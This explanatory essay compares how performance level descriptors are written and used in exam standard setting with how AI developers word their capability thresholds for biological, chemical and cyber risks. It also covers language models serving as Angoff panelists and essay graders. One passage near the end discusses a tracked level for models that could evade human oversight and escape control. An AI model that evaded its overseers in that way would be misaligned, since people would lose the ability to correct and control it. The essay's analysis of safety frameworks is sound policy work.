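The descriptors of the National Assessment of Educational Progress list what students at each level *should* be able to do. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for the assessment, still defines the levels this way in *NAEP Achievement Levels*. The argument for "should" is that a standard states what to demand of students, and observing what they currently do can't settle that. On this view, it is useful to learn that very few students meet the standard.

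The case for "can" starts from how people read results. Someone who learns that a student is proficient will naturally take the descriptor as a list of skills the student has shown, but the student may not have shown all of them. Perie (2009) points out in *PLDs*, a conference presentation, that descriptors read as though a student needs every skill in them, while most tests add up the marks and let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A student who is excellent at fractions and poor at geometry can reach a level whose descriptor includes both.

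Experts usually write "can" descriptors from test results, using item mapping. As in the Bookmark method, they order the questions by difficulty, placing each one at the score where students have a chosen probability, often 0.67, of answering it correctly. They then describe the skills needed for the questions that students at a given level have at least that probability of answering correctly.

Descriptor writers first have to decide which student to describe. Michaels and colleagues use a scale on which the proficient level starts at 212 and has its midpoint at 236. A description of the student at 212 is a short list of skills that all proficient students share. Describing the student at 236 gives a fuller and more typical picture, but includes skills that students near the bottom of the level don't have.

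The probability is also a choice, and changing it can move a question into a different level. The National Assessment orders questions at 0.67 when its panels set cut scores, but its website uses 0.74 for multiple-choice questions, to allow for guessing, and 0.65 for questions with written answers. So "can" in a descriptor means that a student's probability of success meets a threshold that someone chose.

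Washington State's education office (OSPI) avoids claiming too much by naming no skills in its *Reporting Achievement Level Descriptors for the Washington State Summative Math Test* (2023). A Level 3 student "has met grade level expectations on this test" and is likely on track for later grades. The office adds that a student at a given level may not be equally good at all the content, and that factors other than knowledge and skill may affect the score.

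The same document has no descriptor for one important cut score. To meet the state's graduation requirement in mathematics through this test, high-school students need at least 2595 points, a score inside Level 2. A student with 2594 points and a student with 2595 are both told that they have nearly met expectations, although only the second has met the requirement. The descriptors don't describe what the second student can do that the first cannot.

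A panel needs descriptors that state what candidates should be able to do, because it has to know what to look for before it has a cut score, while a report of results needs descriptors that state what candidates can do. The National Assessment has long published "should" statements alongside its results, but Michaels and colleagues suspect that most readers would find "can" statements more useful.

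### Policymakers and subject experts

In Perie's order of work, policymakers decide how demanding each level is, and subject experts decide what it contains. The public can hold policymakers responsible for the consequences of a standard, such as how many schools fail to meet it. Subject experts know which skills build on others and what a nine-year-old can learn. Michaels and colleagues doubt that policymakers or the public know enough about the content to write descriptors, and recommend four to six experts for each subject and grade. Perie would also include policymakers in the drafting, so that they can judge whether the result is politically viable.

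The two questions are hard to separate in practice. Deciding whether advanced students should know more things or know the same things better requires knowledge of the subject, but it also sets what schools are expected to teach. Policymakers who write "satisfactory performance" and leave the rest to a committee have not decided how demanding the level is, because the committee can define almost any performance as satisfactory. In 2007 fewer than half of the states had published policy definitions online.

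Smarter Balanced instead had educators at a workshop draft both the policy definitions and the detailed descriptors, while the states kept the power to approve or reject the whole set. The set is more likely to be consistent when the same people write all of it. But the authorities don't see the standard until the draft is finished, and making it more or less demanding at that point would mean rewriting every detailed descriptor based on it.

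### Rewriting after the cut score

The earliest descriptors were written after the score points had been chosen. In 1984 the National Assessment chose points on its scale and then described the questions that students above each point tended to get right and students below it tended to get wrong. In the original Bookmark method, descriptors similarly summarised the questions between one bookmark and the next. Its developers argued that a descriptor should reflect what students had demonstrated on the test.

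Perie accepts this for a test that only describes students, but not for one that holds them or their schools to account. If the state demands a certain performance, it has to define that performance first and then find the matching score. Otherwise, the policy depends on which questions were chosen for one year's test. People who hold this view object even more to altering a descriptor once the cut score is known, since that changes what the state said it expected.

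Mercado and Egan found in 2005 that descriptors written before standard setting did not match descriptors derived from the resulting cut scores. They suggested using the first version to guide the panel and adjusting it afterwards to reflect what students at each level can do. Smarter Balanced planned for such adjustment by labelling its descriptors "initial" until it had results from a national trial. If descriptors are adjusted repeatedly, parents and teachers may not understand why a level with the same name now means something else.

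In 1996 the National Assessment's Governing Board adopted cut scores very different from those its panels had recommended, and the descriptors had to change to fit. Since 1998 the board has finalised descriptors before standard setting begins.

Adjusting a reporting descriptor makes it more accurate, but adjusting a threshold descriptor to match the score removes the only thing anyone could check the score against, unless the original remains available. Michaels and colleagues recommend comparing the descriptors the panel used with the final ones, and treat a large difference as evidence against the validity of the levels.

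### Placing descriptors on a scale with data

All the methods so far depend on experts to say which statement belongs at which level. Brian North and Günther Schneider instead put that question to a large number of teachers in the research behind the Common European Framework, which they ran in Switzerland between 1993 and 1996.

They began by splitting about 30 existing scales of language ability into single statements and sorting these by topic. In 32 workshops, teachers grouped the statements by the skill each seemed to describe, ordered them by level, and commented on which were clear and relevant. If teachers could not assign a statement to a skill, the statement was probably bad.

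The statements that survived went into questionnaires. At the end of the school year, teachers rated learners they knew, scoring every statement from 0 to 4 according to the conditions under which the learner could be expected to do what it described. The first survey, in 1994, covered English, and the second, in 1995, added French and German. Altogether, almost 300 teachers rated some 2,800 learners from about 500 classes.

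North and Schneider analysed the ratings with the Rasch model, putting "can do" statements in the place of exam questions, so that β is now the difficulty of a statement. In the simplest version the teacher only answers yes or no. If *p* is the probability of a yes, the model can be written as

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ − β

Suppose a learner has an 80% chance of a yes on one statement and a 50% chance on another. The left-hand side is 1.39 for the first and 0 for the second, so the second statement is 1.39 units more difficult. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels out the learner's ability, so a weaker learner with a 50% chance on the first statement should have a 20% chance on the second, which is also a difference of 1.39. If the model holds, the distance between two statements is the same whether the teachers rated strong learners or weak ones.

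For ratings from 0 to 4, the model treats each rating above 0 as a step up from the rating below it. The log of the odds of receiving rating *k* rather than *k* − 1 is θ − β − τₖ, where τₖ is the difficulty of that step and is the same for every statement.

Because no teacher could rate a whole class on hundreds of statements, the project used seven questionnaires of 50 statements each in the first year, ranging from one for learners with 80 hours of English to one for advanced speakers. Neighbouring questionnaires shared some statements. If the shared statements come out 0.5 units easier on one questionnaire than on the next, the two questionnaires' scales have different starting points, and adding 0.5 to the difficulty of every statement on the first puts both on the same scale. The 1995 survey reused statements about spoken interaction to link the two years.

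The analysis also showed that some statements did not work. The project dropped those about sociocultural competence and the appreciation of literature, perhaps because they measured something other than language ability, were vague, or required teachers to know their students better than they did. It also dropped those about telephoning, formal meetings and other work tasks, because teachers never saw students do these in class and had to guess how well they could. Statements about needing repetition or simplification also failed, but they worked when rewritten as conditions on something the learner could do.

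Other statements were harder for some groups than for others. Teachers thought adult beginners found real-life tasks much easier than 14-year-olds did. North and Schneider avoided such statements as far as they could when they wrote the summaries of the six levels.

Later studies found much the same order. DIALANG, a European project that built online language tests, asked 304 people taking its Finnish tests to rate themselves on statements mostly borrowed from the framework. Over 90% of the statements fitted the model, and their difficulties correlated at 0.83 with North's original values, or 0.897 without one statement that behaved strangely. A project at the University of Basel found a correlation of 0.899. These are impressive figures for different people in different settings. (A correlation would be just as high if every statement had become harder by the same amount, so it supports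 the order and spacing of the statements more than the position of any level.)

The method measures how difficult teachers believe a task is for their learners, so it failed for tasks the teachers had not seen. It also needs many learners at every level. The project had included very few statements for C2, the highest level, so the project team wrote most of the C2 descriptors afterwards. The Council of Europe's *CEFR Companion volume* has since replaced the 2001 descriptors with an updated set and added a level below A1.

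The ratings only ranked the statements by difficulty, so the researchers had to choose where to divide the scale into six levels. A university that requires B2 for admission can learn from the framework what a B2 student can probably do, but whether that is enough depends on the university's lectures.

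## Whether descriptions make judges agree

Examining bodies describe the borderline candidate partly so that a dozen panelists will all have the same person in mind. In Ottawa in 2025, the Canadian panelists had an approved definition and still placed their first bookmarks far apart, but one meeting can't show whether they would have been further apart without it. Researchers have studied whether descriptions improve agreement since at least the early 1980s, and their findings are easy to misread because panelists can agree with one another and still be wrong.

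### Agreement, stability and accuracy

Suppose ten panelists agree closely on an exam's cut score, each putting it within a point of 70%. A second panel works from the same description and agrees just as closely on 60%, so the cut score is unstable because it depends on which panel sets it. Candidates whose supervisors consider them only just competent then average 55% on the exam. Both panels predicted these candidates' scores inaccurately, and no one could have known this from how closely the panelists agreed.

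Accuracy here means only that panelists correctly predict how borderline candidates will perform. Nobody can check the standard itself in this way. Cizek's 1993 definition, as explained in *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), treats standard setting as properly following a rational procedure and avoids mentioning a "true" cut score. Checking the predictions is awkward too, because someone has to decide which real candidates were borderline. Researchers who identify them by their scores on the same test have already assumed a cut score.

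Agreement does provide some information about how stable a panel's average cut score is. If *J* panelists judge independently and their cut scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of their average is *s*/√*J*. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, ten faculty members at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates judged a 120-question exam without discussing individual questions. Their cut scores ranged from 59% to 81%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so the standard error is 7.4/√10, or 2.3 points. Two panels recruited the same way could easily differ by three or four points by chance.

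Most panels discuss their judgments, which undermines the calculation. Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, a review of research on the Angoff method, reports MacCann and Stanley's objection that panelists who have influenced one another are no longer independent, so the spread of their judgments is a poor guide to what a new panel would do. Ricker also worries that agreement produced by discussion and data may not reflect what panelists expect of the candidate, which would defeat the purpose of asking experts for their judgment.

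### What a shared definition changes

Different methods of standard setting often produce different cut scores for the same test. Francis and Holmes (1983), in *Criterion-Referenced Standard-Setting in Certification and Licensure*, suggested that this might be because the judges had never adequately defined the minimally competent candidate, rather than because of the methods themselves. Each method would then be measuring a different idea of that person. They reviewed studies that gave judges no help in forming the idea, studies that used discussion and relevant documents, and studies that used data from the test. They then described two standard-setting exercises of their own that combined these techniques. Combining them may be sensible for an examining body, but then no one can tell what the definition contributed.

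In 1991 Mills, Melican and Ahluwalia described a way to train judges to agree on a definition before rating any questions. Their practical guidance did not establish how much difference such a definition makes.

The best evidence on whether a shared description makes judges agree comes from a meta-analysis by Hurtz and Auerbach (2003), which pooled about 30 years of research on variations of the Angoff method. Panels whose judges used a common definition of the minimally competent candidate tended to agree more closely. Panels that discussed their estimates also tended to agree more closely, and they tended to set higher cut scores. Data on how candidates had performed tended to lower the cut scores. Panels that used a common definition and later discussed their estimates set the highest cut scores on average and agreed most closely.

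So definitions probably help judges agree. The evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide, since panels that use a common definition may also recruit and train their judges more carefully. One possible explanation for the higher cut scores is that panelists gradually raise their standard together during discussion, as drafters often do, and agree on a candidate who is better than minimally competent.

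*Insights into the Angoff method*, a simulation study, cites an experiment in which judges discussed their estimates without seeing any test results. Their estimates for each question moved closer together but no closer to the proportion of candidates who answered correctly, so the judges had evidently learned about one another's opinions but little about the candidates.

Panelists who share a description can still differ in what else they consider. In 2005 Ferdous and Plake divided panelists into those who set low, medium and high cut scores and interviewed the groups separately. All of them reported paying attention to the performance level descriptors. Only those who set the lowest cut scores also reported thinking about the testing requirements of the No Child Left Behind Act, a difference that a better description of the student wouldn't have removed.

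The wording of the question judges are asked may also matter. *Standard setting anchor statements* reports a trial in which two groups, of seven and eight judges, set cut scores for the same two 100-question tests. Each group used both the Angoff method and the importance ratings that Burr and colleagues prefer, which is a good way to avoid mistaking differences between the groups for differences between the methods. But the trial changed the whole task, from predicting candidates' answers to rating the importance of knowledge, so it can't isolate the effect of describing the candidate differently.

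### Names that compete with definitions

One experiment did hold the definitions constant, but it tested the names of performance levels. Burt (2004), in *Connotations of Performance Level Categories Used in High Stakes Testing*, surveyed 167 American teachers and school administrators online. They first rated seven common level names on a scale from 1 (no mastery) to 7 (mastery). Later in the survey, Burt split them into three groups and gave each group one state's names for three levels. All groups saw the same definitions, taken from the National Assessment of Educational Progress.

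| Level name | Average rating without a definition | Average rating with a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Limited knowledge | 2.20 | 2.64 |
| Basic | 3.47 | 3.52 |
| Apprentice | 3.88 | 3.77 |
| Satisfactory | 4.19 | 4.79 |
| Proficient | 5.34 | 5.53 |
| Advanced | 6.10 | 6.35 |
| Distinguished | 6.21 | 6.66 |

"Satisfactory" and "proficient" both name the level that counts as passing. They were 1.15 points apart without definitions and 0.74 apart with identical ones. For "limited knowledge" and "apprentice", which both name the level below, the gap fell from 1.68 points to 1.13. The definitions therefore removed about a third of each gap. The rest presumably came from the names, since nothing else about the levels differed.

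This is probably an imprecise measure of what a definition can do. The same people rated the bare names first, which may have anchored their later answers, and the definitions were general and left a lot to the reader. Only 41% of the people Burt contacted responded, and 17% of those who did had taken part in standard setting. Burt also didn't test whether names move cut scores, because that would have required running experimental panels. In 2010, she and her supervisor, Laura Stapleton, published a paper on the connotations of level names. A later survey of 51 teachers and 50 parents, covering 73 names, likewise found that people read different amounts of achievement into names for the same level.

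The result is a reason to choose level names late when drafting descriptors and to keep them neutral, because a reader who sees "satisfactory" above a demanding definition will tend to read the definition as less demanding than it is.

### Picturing the borderline candidate

A definition can help only if panelists can use it to predict what a candidate will do. Ronald Berk called imagining a group of minimally competent examinees a "nearly impossible cognitive task", and Lorrie Shepard thought the Angoff method required more than human minds can process.

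Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested judges under conditions that should have favoured them. They asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-question science test used across the district. The teachers' predictions weren't very accurate for the whole group and were worse for the borderline students. As Impara and Plake point out, a cut score based on such estimates is questionable if panelists cannot make them accurately.

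*Relations between observed item difficulty levels and Angoff minimum passing levels* (Goodwin, 1999) reached a more encouraging result. It compared judges' estimates with the performance of real borderline examinees. The correlation was 0.55, about the same as for the whole group of examinees, and 61% of the estimates for borderline examinees counted as accurate. For the whole group, 61% were overestimates, and the average difference was 0.12.

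Correlations and errors on single questions don't show directly how far off the cut score will be. If a judge sets every probability 0.2 too high, the estimates can still correlate perfectly with the real results. A judge can also be wrong about most questions and still arrive at a reasonable cut score, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the total. Ricker gives the average difference for Goodwin's borderline group as only 0.03. On a test of 50 questions, an average error of that size would move the cut score by 1.5 marks, while an average error of 0.12 would move it by six.

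Plake and Impara later obtained results closer to Goodwin's. In 2001 they suggested that the teachers in their earlier study had probably had too little training and practice. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the two studies differed in other ways. Expertise also appears to matter. Maurer and colleagues (1991) worked in a setting where they could confidently tell experts from non-experts and estimate the "true" score for each question, and they found that the experts' judgments were more accurate and more reliable.

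Going back to Angoff's original yes-or-no judgment is one way to make the task easier. Impara and Plake found in 1997 that it gave essentially the same cut score as estimating percentages, although their panel had just estimated percentages for the same purpose. In 2002, Chinn and Hertz used a separate group of judges for each method. Judges found the yes-or-no version easier, but its cut scores changed more from round to round and depended more on the data judges were shown, so the easier task didn't necessarily give them a firmer idea of the candidate.

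Giraud, Impara and Plake (2005), in *Teachers' Conceptions of the Target Examinee in Angoff Standard Setting*, asked panelists what they had in mind. The teachers' descriptions were similar across subjects and grades and reflected the definitions that workshop leaders had given them. The panelists had absorbed the definition, which can be read as a success. But a child who barely qualifies as proficient in third-grade reading should have little in common with one who barely qualifies in eighth-grade mathematics, so teachers who describe both in the same terms may have learned some general phrases about barely proficient students without forming a clear idea of what either child can do.

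Katz (2019) summarises several more studies of this kind in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition*. Skorupski and Hambleton (2005) gave panelists questionnaires at successive points in a meeting and found that their understanding of the descriptors and their confidence in their own judgments were still developing as the meeting went on. The panelists in Hein and Skaggs's focus groups (2009 and 2010) had trouble with the wording of descriptors and with imagining a group of barely qualified students. Ricker suggests that the questions, the discussion or tiredness may also shift a panelist's idea of the candidate during a long session.

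Katz doubts that interviews and questionnaires can show how panelists reach their judgments, because people can report only the thinking they are aware of. A panelist may sincerely say that the definition guided every judgment while relying mostly on memories of a few students.

### Asking a second panel

Far fewer studies have repeated the work with a new panel, although this is the most direct test of whether a description means the same thing to different people. In the best-known results, which Ricker reports, Plake, Impara and Irwin found that panels judging the same questions in two different years gave similar estimates. The estimates were as consistent between years as individual judges were within a year.

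Repeat results are not always this good. At one medical school, two panels used a modified Angoff method on the same multiple-choice paper on two occasions six months apart. Reliability between raters was 0.81 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect, but reliability between occasions was only 0.59. All 78 students passed with the Angoff cut score, while a cut score one standard deviation below the students' average would have failed 12. Neither result proves that the Angoff cut score was wrong, since all the students may have been competent, but the agreement between raters alone would have made the procedure seem more dependable than it was.

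If the same staff train the original and repeat panels, use the same examples and show them the same failure rates, the panels may reach similar cut scores for reasons that have little to do with the written description. To test the description itself, the organisers would have to give it to people who had not met the first panel or its trainers. The studies of repeat panels don't appear to have done this.

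### Language models as panelists

Five language models also did the same task in the United Arab Emirates study. Each received the same training slides, the questions with their correct answers, and the students' past grades. The definition described a student who "studies an average amount of time" and has enough knowledge for a borderline pass, but it did not name anything the student could or could not do.

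The models' average cut score was 68.9%, against 69.1% for the faculty, and 52 of the 73 students passed under either. The models' individual cut scores ranged from 66% to 72%, a much narrower spread than the faculty's. Differences in overall strictness accounted for 16.4% of the variation in the faculty's estimates and 2.6% in the models'.

Asked afterwards how they had conceived of the candidate, the models gave very different accounts. GPT and Claude described a student with basic knowledge who struggles with more complex reasoning, and Grok described one who makes predictable mistakes. DeepSeek used the grades to find students near the pass mark. MedGemma did not describe a student at all and worked from the difficulty of the questions. The models agreed on the score without agreeing on the candidate, so their agreement is not evidence that the definition had a clear meaning. (A model's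 account of its method may also be unreliable, for much the same reason that Katz distrusts panelists' accounts.)

The models' estimates correlated somewhat better with the students' results (0.55) than the faculty's did (0.44). But the estimates were for borderline students and the results were for the whole class, so the correlation mostly tests whether a judge can tell hard questions from easy ones. Neither group repeated its estimates on a second occasion. There were also only five models, and some may have learned from much the same text, so a small spread in their estimates could reflect similar training.

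Experiments in which models mark answers show how misleading agreement can be near a cut score. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), models scored essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with a threshold of 600 points. With the most severe of the inexpensive models, 56% of all the essays passed on their reference scores but failed on the model's. Using 100 essays with known scores to correct the model's severity cut these wrongful fails to 10%, but 16% of essays now passed when they should have failed, so more than a quarter were still misclassified. The paper also compares ways of detecting changes in a model's scoring. Monitoring agreement on 50 essays detected one large change 93% of the time, but could not show whether the model had become stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

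### Sadler and Wolf on the limits of words

The experiments don't settle whether better drafting could remove the remaining disagreement. The Australian assessment researcher Royce Sadler argued in *Specifying and Promulgating Achievement Standards* (1987) that it could not, because most standards worth describing are fuzzy. A sharp criterion, such as whether a sum is correct, has a definite point at which the answer changes from no to yes. A fuzzy one, such as whether an essay is coherent, varies by degrees, and the meaning of the words used to describe it depends on the setting. "Fluent", for example, means something different for a nine-year-old reading aloud than for a court interpreter.

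Replacing a vague word with a more specific phrase often just gives examiners something else to interpret. If "well written" becomes "contains few grammatical errors", they have to decide how many are few and whether a misplaced comma counts. They could set a limit of three, but then a short essay with three serious errors passes and a long one with four trivial errors fails. Examiners who find this result absurd must already have had an idea of good writing that the rule did not capture.

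Sadler concluded that people learn what such words mean largely from examples. He recommended publishing verbal descriptions together with exemplars, pieces of real work that show the standard. Each level needs several exemplars, because work quite different from any one of them could meet the same standard. The description helps readers see which features of the exemplars matter.

National Vocational Qualifications, introduced in Britain from 1986, relied mainly on written descriptions of competence at work. These were supposed to be so clear that an assessor could compare what a candidate did with the written criteria. In *Competence-Based Assessment* (1995), Alison Wolf writes that performance criteria alone proved insufficient. Drafters added range statements, which listed the circumstances in which a candidate had to perform, and then requirements about knowledge and evidence, in what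 she called a "never-ending spiral of specification".

In a hypothetical example of the spiral, a standard requires a receptionist to "deal with visitors promptly". Assessors disagree about whether couriers are visitors, so the drafters list the kinds of visitor. The list includes "difficult visitors", and assessors now disagree about how difficult they have to be. The drafters then add guidance requiring evidence from "a reasonable range of situations". Each addition answers a real question, but the document gets longer and still contains words that assessors can read differently. Wolf also found that assessors judged performances partly by their own idea of what a competent worker was like, and made allowances for the conditions in which the candidate worked.

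Wolf's argument is strongest against the hope that a stranger could apply the criteria correctly from the text alone. Extra detail can still help. The receptionist's standard settled the question of couriers, and if most disputes were about couriers, the extra line was useful. Drafters can stop adding detail when the remaining disputes are rare or unimportant, but they need to have watched assessors use the text to know when that is.

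### Whether examples and training are enough

Defenders of written standards can accept nearly all of this and reply that examiners only need to agree well enough for the decision at hand. On this view, examples and training can produce that much agreement even if the words don't have perfectly fixed meanings.

Research on judgment gives this reply some support. Katz describes experiments by Nilsson, Olsson and Juslin that compared five models of how people estimate probabilities. In the model that best matched people's behaviour, they compare a new case with all the similar cases they remember. A panelist who reads about a borderline student might likewise recall students who fit the description and how they did on similar questions. If so, panelists with different memories will get different answers from the same description.

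This would help explain why panelists in Ottawa could find a definition clear and still disagree. It also affects who should be on a panel. Katz considers a test for prospective French teachers. An experienced French teacher knows the language and the job, but has mostly watched schoolchildren attempt French questions. Someone who trains teachers has seen many future teachers attempt them, so has more relevant cases to remember.

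Examples can also narrow panelists' picture of the candidate. Katz warns that people give more weight to what a definition states than to what it only implies. If the definition's one example of a minor weakness concerns fractions, panelists may forget that the candidate is probably weak at decimals too. Using several exemplars, as Sadler advises, reduces this risk but gives panelists more to read and remember.

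Automated marking also suggests that a concrete answer helps judges agree. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared language models marking exam answers with and without a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains and what each part is worth. With the rubric, small, cheap models gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of model accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without it, the models gave higher scores and agreed less. Almost all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer. But exam questions like these are a favourable case, because an official answer nearly settles what counts as correct, whereas no single piece of work can show everything that a minimally competent doctor might do.

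Training has less direct support than its inclusion in every manual suggests. Ricker strongly recommends it, and the meta-analysis's findings on discussion are consistent with the idea that panelists can learn a common standard. But it is still only a hypothesis that training explains the difference between Impara and Plake's two results, and a trained panel may only be learning to give its trainers' answers. A convincing test would train two groups separately with the same materials, then compare their judgments of new candidates whose ability was known from another source.

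Examiners who share a profession and a marking task can still disagree widely on particular answers. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners' marks for 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. On 12 of the answers, the examiners' averages all lay between 5.5 and 6.3. On the other three, one examiner gave marks of 1 to 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. An average over all 15 would have hidden most of this disagreement. Showing the examiners more answers of the kind they already agreed on would probably not have helped. An exemplar of the contested kind would have needed an official mark, so somebody with authority over the exam would first have had to decide which examiner was right.

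## How AI developers word their capability thresholds

School tests describe a performance level in several texts, from a one-sentence policy definition to detailed descriptors and a cut score, whereas AI developers usually describe a capability threshold in one short paragraph. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have such paragraphs for biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have them for cyberattacks. These paragraphs have many of the same problems as exam descriptors, and a few of the same solutions.

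### The versions in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was the fifth version of the policy that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) dates from April. It still appears to be current, because Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses that model separately against the framework's two kinds of capability level.

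OpenAI's thresholds are less settled. In August 2026 the company announced a rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (April 2025) because, Constantin reports, the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still used the old framework to classify Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that at the end of September the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices. The 2025 wording therefore seems to be the latest published, though it may soon be replaced.

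Reaching a threshold has different consequences at different companies. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at its "High" level until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

### Weapons in the hands of non-specialists

The first group of thresholds mainly concerns people who currently lack the skill or money to make biological or chemical weapons. The table divides each threshold into six parts. "Empty" marks a part that the developer left out, and italics mark degree words, meaning words of amount without a number. The last row gives the exam text that each threshold most resembles.

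| Part | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | People with *basic* technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a *basic* relevant technical background | *Low to medium* resourced actors |
| Task | Create or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and deploy it | Create known biological or chemical threats | "Reference scenarios" |
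| Amount of help | "*Significantly* help" | "*Meaningful* counterfactual assistance" that enables the task | "Uplift" |
| Baseline | Empty | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| Conditions | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Harm | "*Serious* potential for *catastrophic* damages" | Empty (a separate column describes the risk) | "Additional expected harm at *severe* scale" |
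| Closest exam text | Policy definition | Threshold descriptor, with gaps | Policy definition |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the users' knowledge, while Google DeepMind describes their resources. A wealthy beginner fits the first two descriptions but perhaps not the third. The first two also differ slightly, because a computer science graduate has the kind of degree Anthropic mentions but arguably not the *relevant* background that OpenAI requires. A trial that recruited computer scientists would therefore be better evidence about Anthropic's threshold than about OpenAI's.

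The tasks differ more. The users in Anthropic's threshold have to make or obtain a weapon and also deploy it, while those in OpenAI's only have to create it. On a literal reading, a model that helped only with making the weapon could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's framework does not describe its reference scenarios, so an outsider cannot tell what the users are supposed to accomplish.

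None of the three companies quantifies the help. OpenAI comes closest to describing a definite change, because the assistance has to *enable* novices to do something. But "enable" is more demanding than "meaningful assistance". If a group succeeds in five months with the model instead of ten without it, the model has probably given meaningful assistance, but it has not enabled the group to succeed, because the group would have succeeded anyway. And if the model raises a group's chance of success from 1% to 3%, one evaluator could correctly say that the risk has tripled, and another that 97% of such groups still fail.

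OpenAI and Google DeepMind define the baseline better because they fix it, which keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed. If 10% of a trial's participants can complete a task with the tools of 2021, and each of three successive models adds five percentage points, no model looks much more dangerous than the one before it. Compared with 2021, however, the third model has raised the success rate from 10% to 25%. But the comparison becomes more artificial every year, because experimenters have to keep one group away from AI tools that many people now use every day. It also does not show what a new model adds to the tools people already have.

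Google DeepMind's threshold compares the model with a world that has no generative AI. Later, when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider what other publicly available models can do. Examining bodies similarly keep their performance level descriptors unchanged and adjust the cut score.

The row for conditions is empty throughout, though good exam descriptors state them. For these thresholds, the conditions would include how long the users have, what equipment they can use and how many attempts they get. Some conditions appear elsewhere in the frameworks. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as applying to models without mitigations, and says that its evaluators try to give a model suitable tools and computing power. These statements don't specify what the users have. A group with an afternoon and a group with three months could produce very different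 results, and an evaluator could cite either.

Only OpenAI, of the three developers, gives figures for harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and adopts no particular legal definition. Google DeepMind's new glossary defines terms such as "safety case" and "alert threshold", but not "severe harm".

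OpenAI also lists the harm in a separate column of its table, next to the capability that could lead to it, which makes the threshold easier to apply. An evaluator only has to judge what novices could do with the model. Google DeepMind calls its threshold a capability level, but it is partly a risk threshold, because the evaluator also has to estimate how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how bad the results would be. As the Frontier Model Forum noted about risk thresholds, nobody has the historical data for such estimates.

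Google DeepMind describes its method in terms that a standard-setting panel would recognise. It analyses the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines the critical level as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to do so. A list of those capabilities would be a threshold descriptor, and very close to a description of a minimally dangerous model. The published threshold does not contain the list, which is slightly odd given the method.

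OpenAI's framework is organised more like a set of exam descriptors. It first defines each level in general terms. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical capabilities, the next level, create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. After these policy definitions, OpenAI sets a specific threshold for each area of risk, much as Perie recommends for school tests.

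### "Significant" and "severe"

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added tracked capability levels, which cover less extreme risks than the critical levels. The company added them to find and evaluate such risks sooner, according to the April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The tracked level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has the same users and unpublished scenarios as the critical level. It applies when the model's help creates a "material risk" of attacks whose harm could be "significant but not severe".

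*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal-view post by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels because they make the company act before a risk becomes severe. But it criticises these two definitions, saying that they differ only in the words "significant" and "severe" and that the framework does not explain the difference in practice.

The Council of Europe's guidelines for language descriptors warn against levels that differ only in this way. The mistake matters more in AI thresholds than on a report card. A model at the critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the developer has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and Google DeepMind recommends a specific level of security for it. A model at the tracked level needs a less demanding assessment.

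The wording differs a little more than the post suggests, because the critical level refers to *expected* harm, which is the harm an event would cause multiplied by its probability. This difference is also a problem. A model might add one chance in 10,000 per year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, which amounts to ten additional expected deaths a year. That model probably falls short of the critical level if "at severe scale" describes the expected harm, but it may well have reached it if the phrase describes the attack. Google DeepMind could remove this ambiguity by stating the size of the event and the added probability separately, even if it could only estimate both roughly.

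The framework's one other tracked level concerns models that might evade human oversight. A model reaches it when it is aware enough of its situation, and able enough to avoid basic oversight, that the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. The GovAI post calls this definition notably vague, but it has the advantage of assigning the burden of proof, since a model whose tests are inconclusive has reached the level. An examiner who applied the same rule would fail every candidate whose competence was in doubt, which is harsh on candidates but sensible when the alternative is an unsupervised model that may be able to escape control.

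### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's policy contains no separate threshold for cyberattacks. The table covers OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's critical level.

| Part | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | Empty | Empty |
| Task | Complete operations against "*reasonably* hardened targets", or finding and exploiting "*operationally relevant* vulnerabilities" | "*High impact* cyber attacks" |
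| Amount of help | Removes bottlenecks, for example by automating the task | "*Sufficient* uplift" |
| Baseline | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no date | No generative AI |
| Conditions | Empty | Empty |
| Harm | Empty (a separate column describes the risk) | "Additional expected harm at *severe* scale" |
| Closest exam text | Range descriptor | Policy definition |

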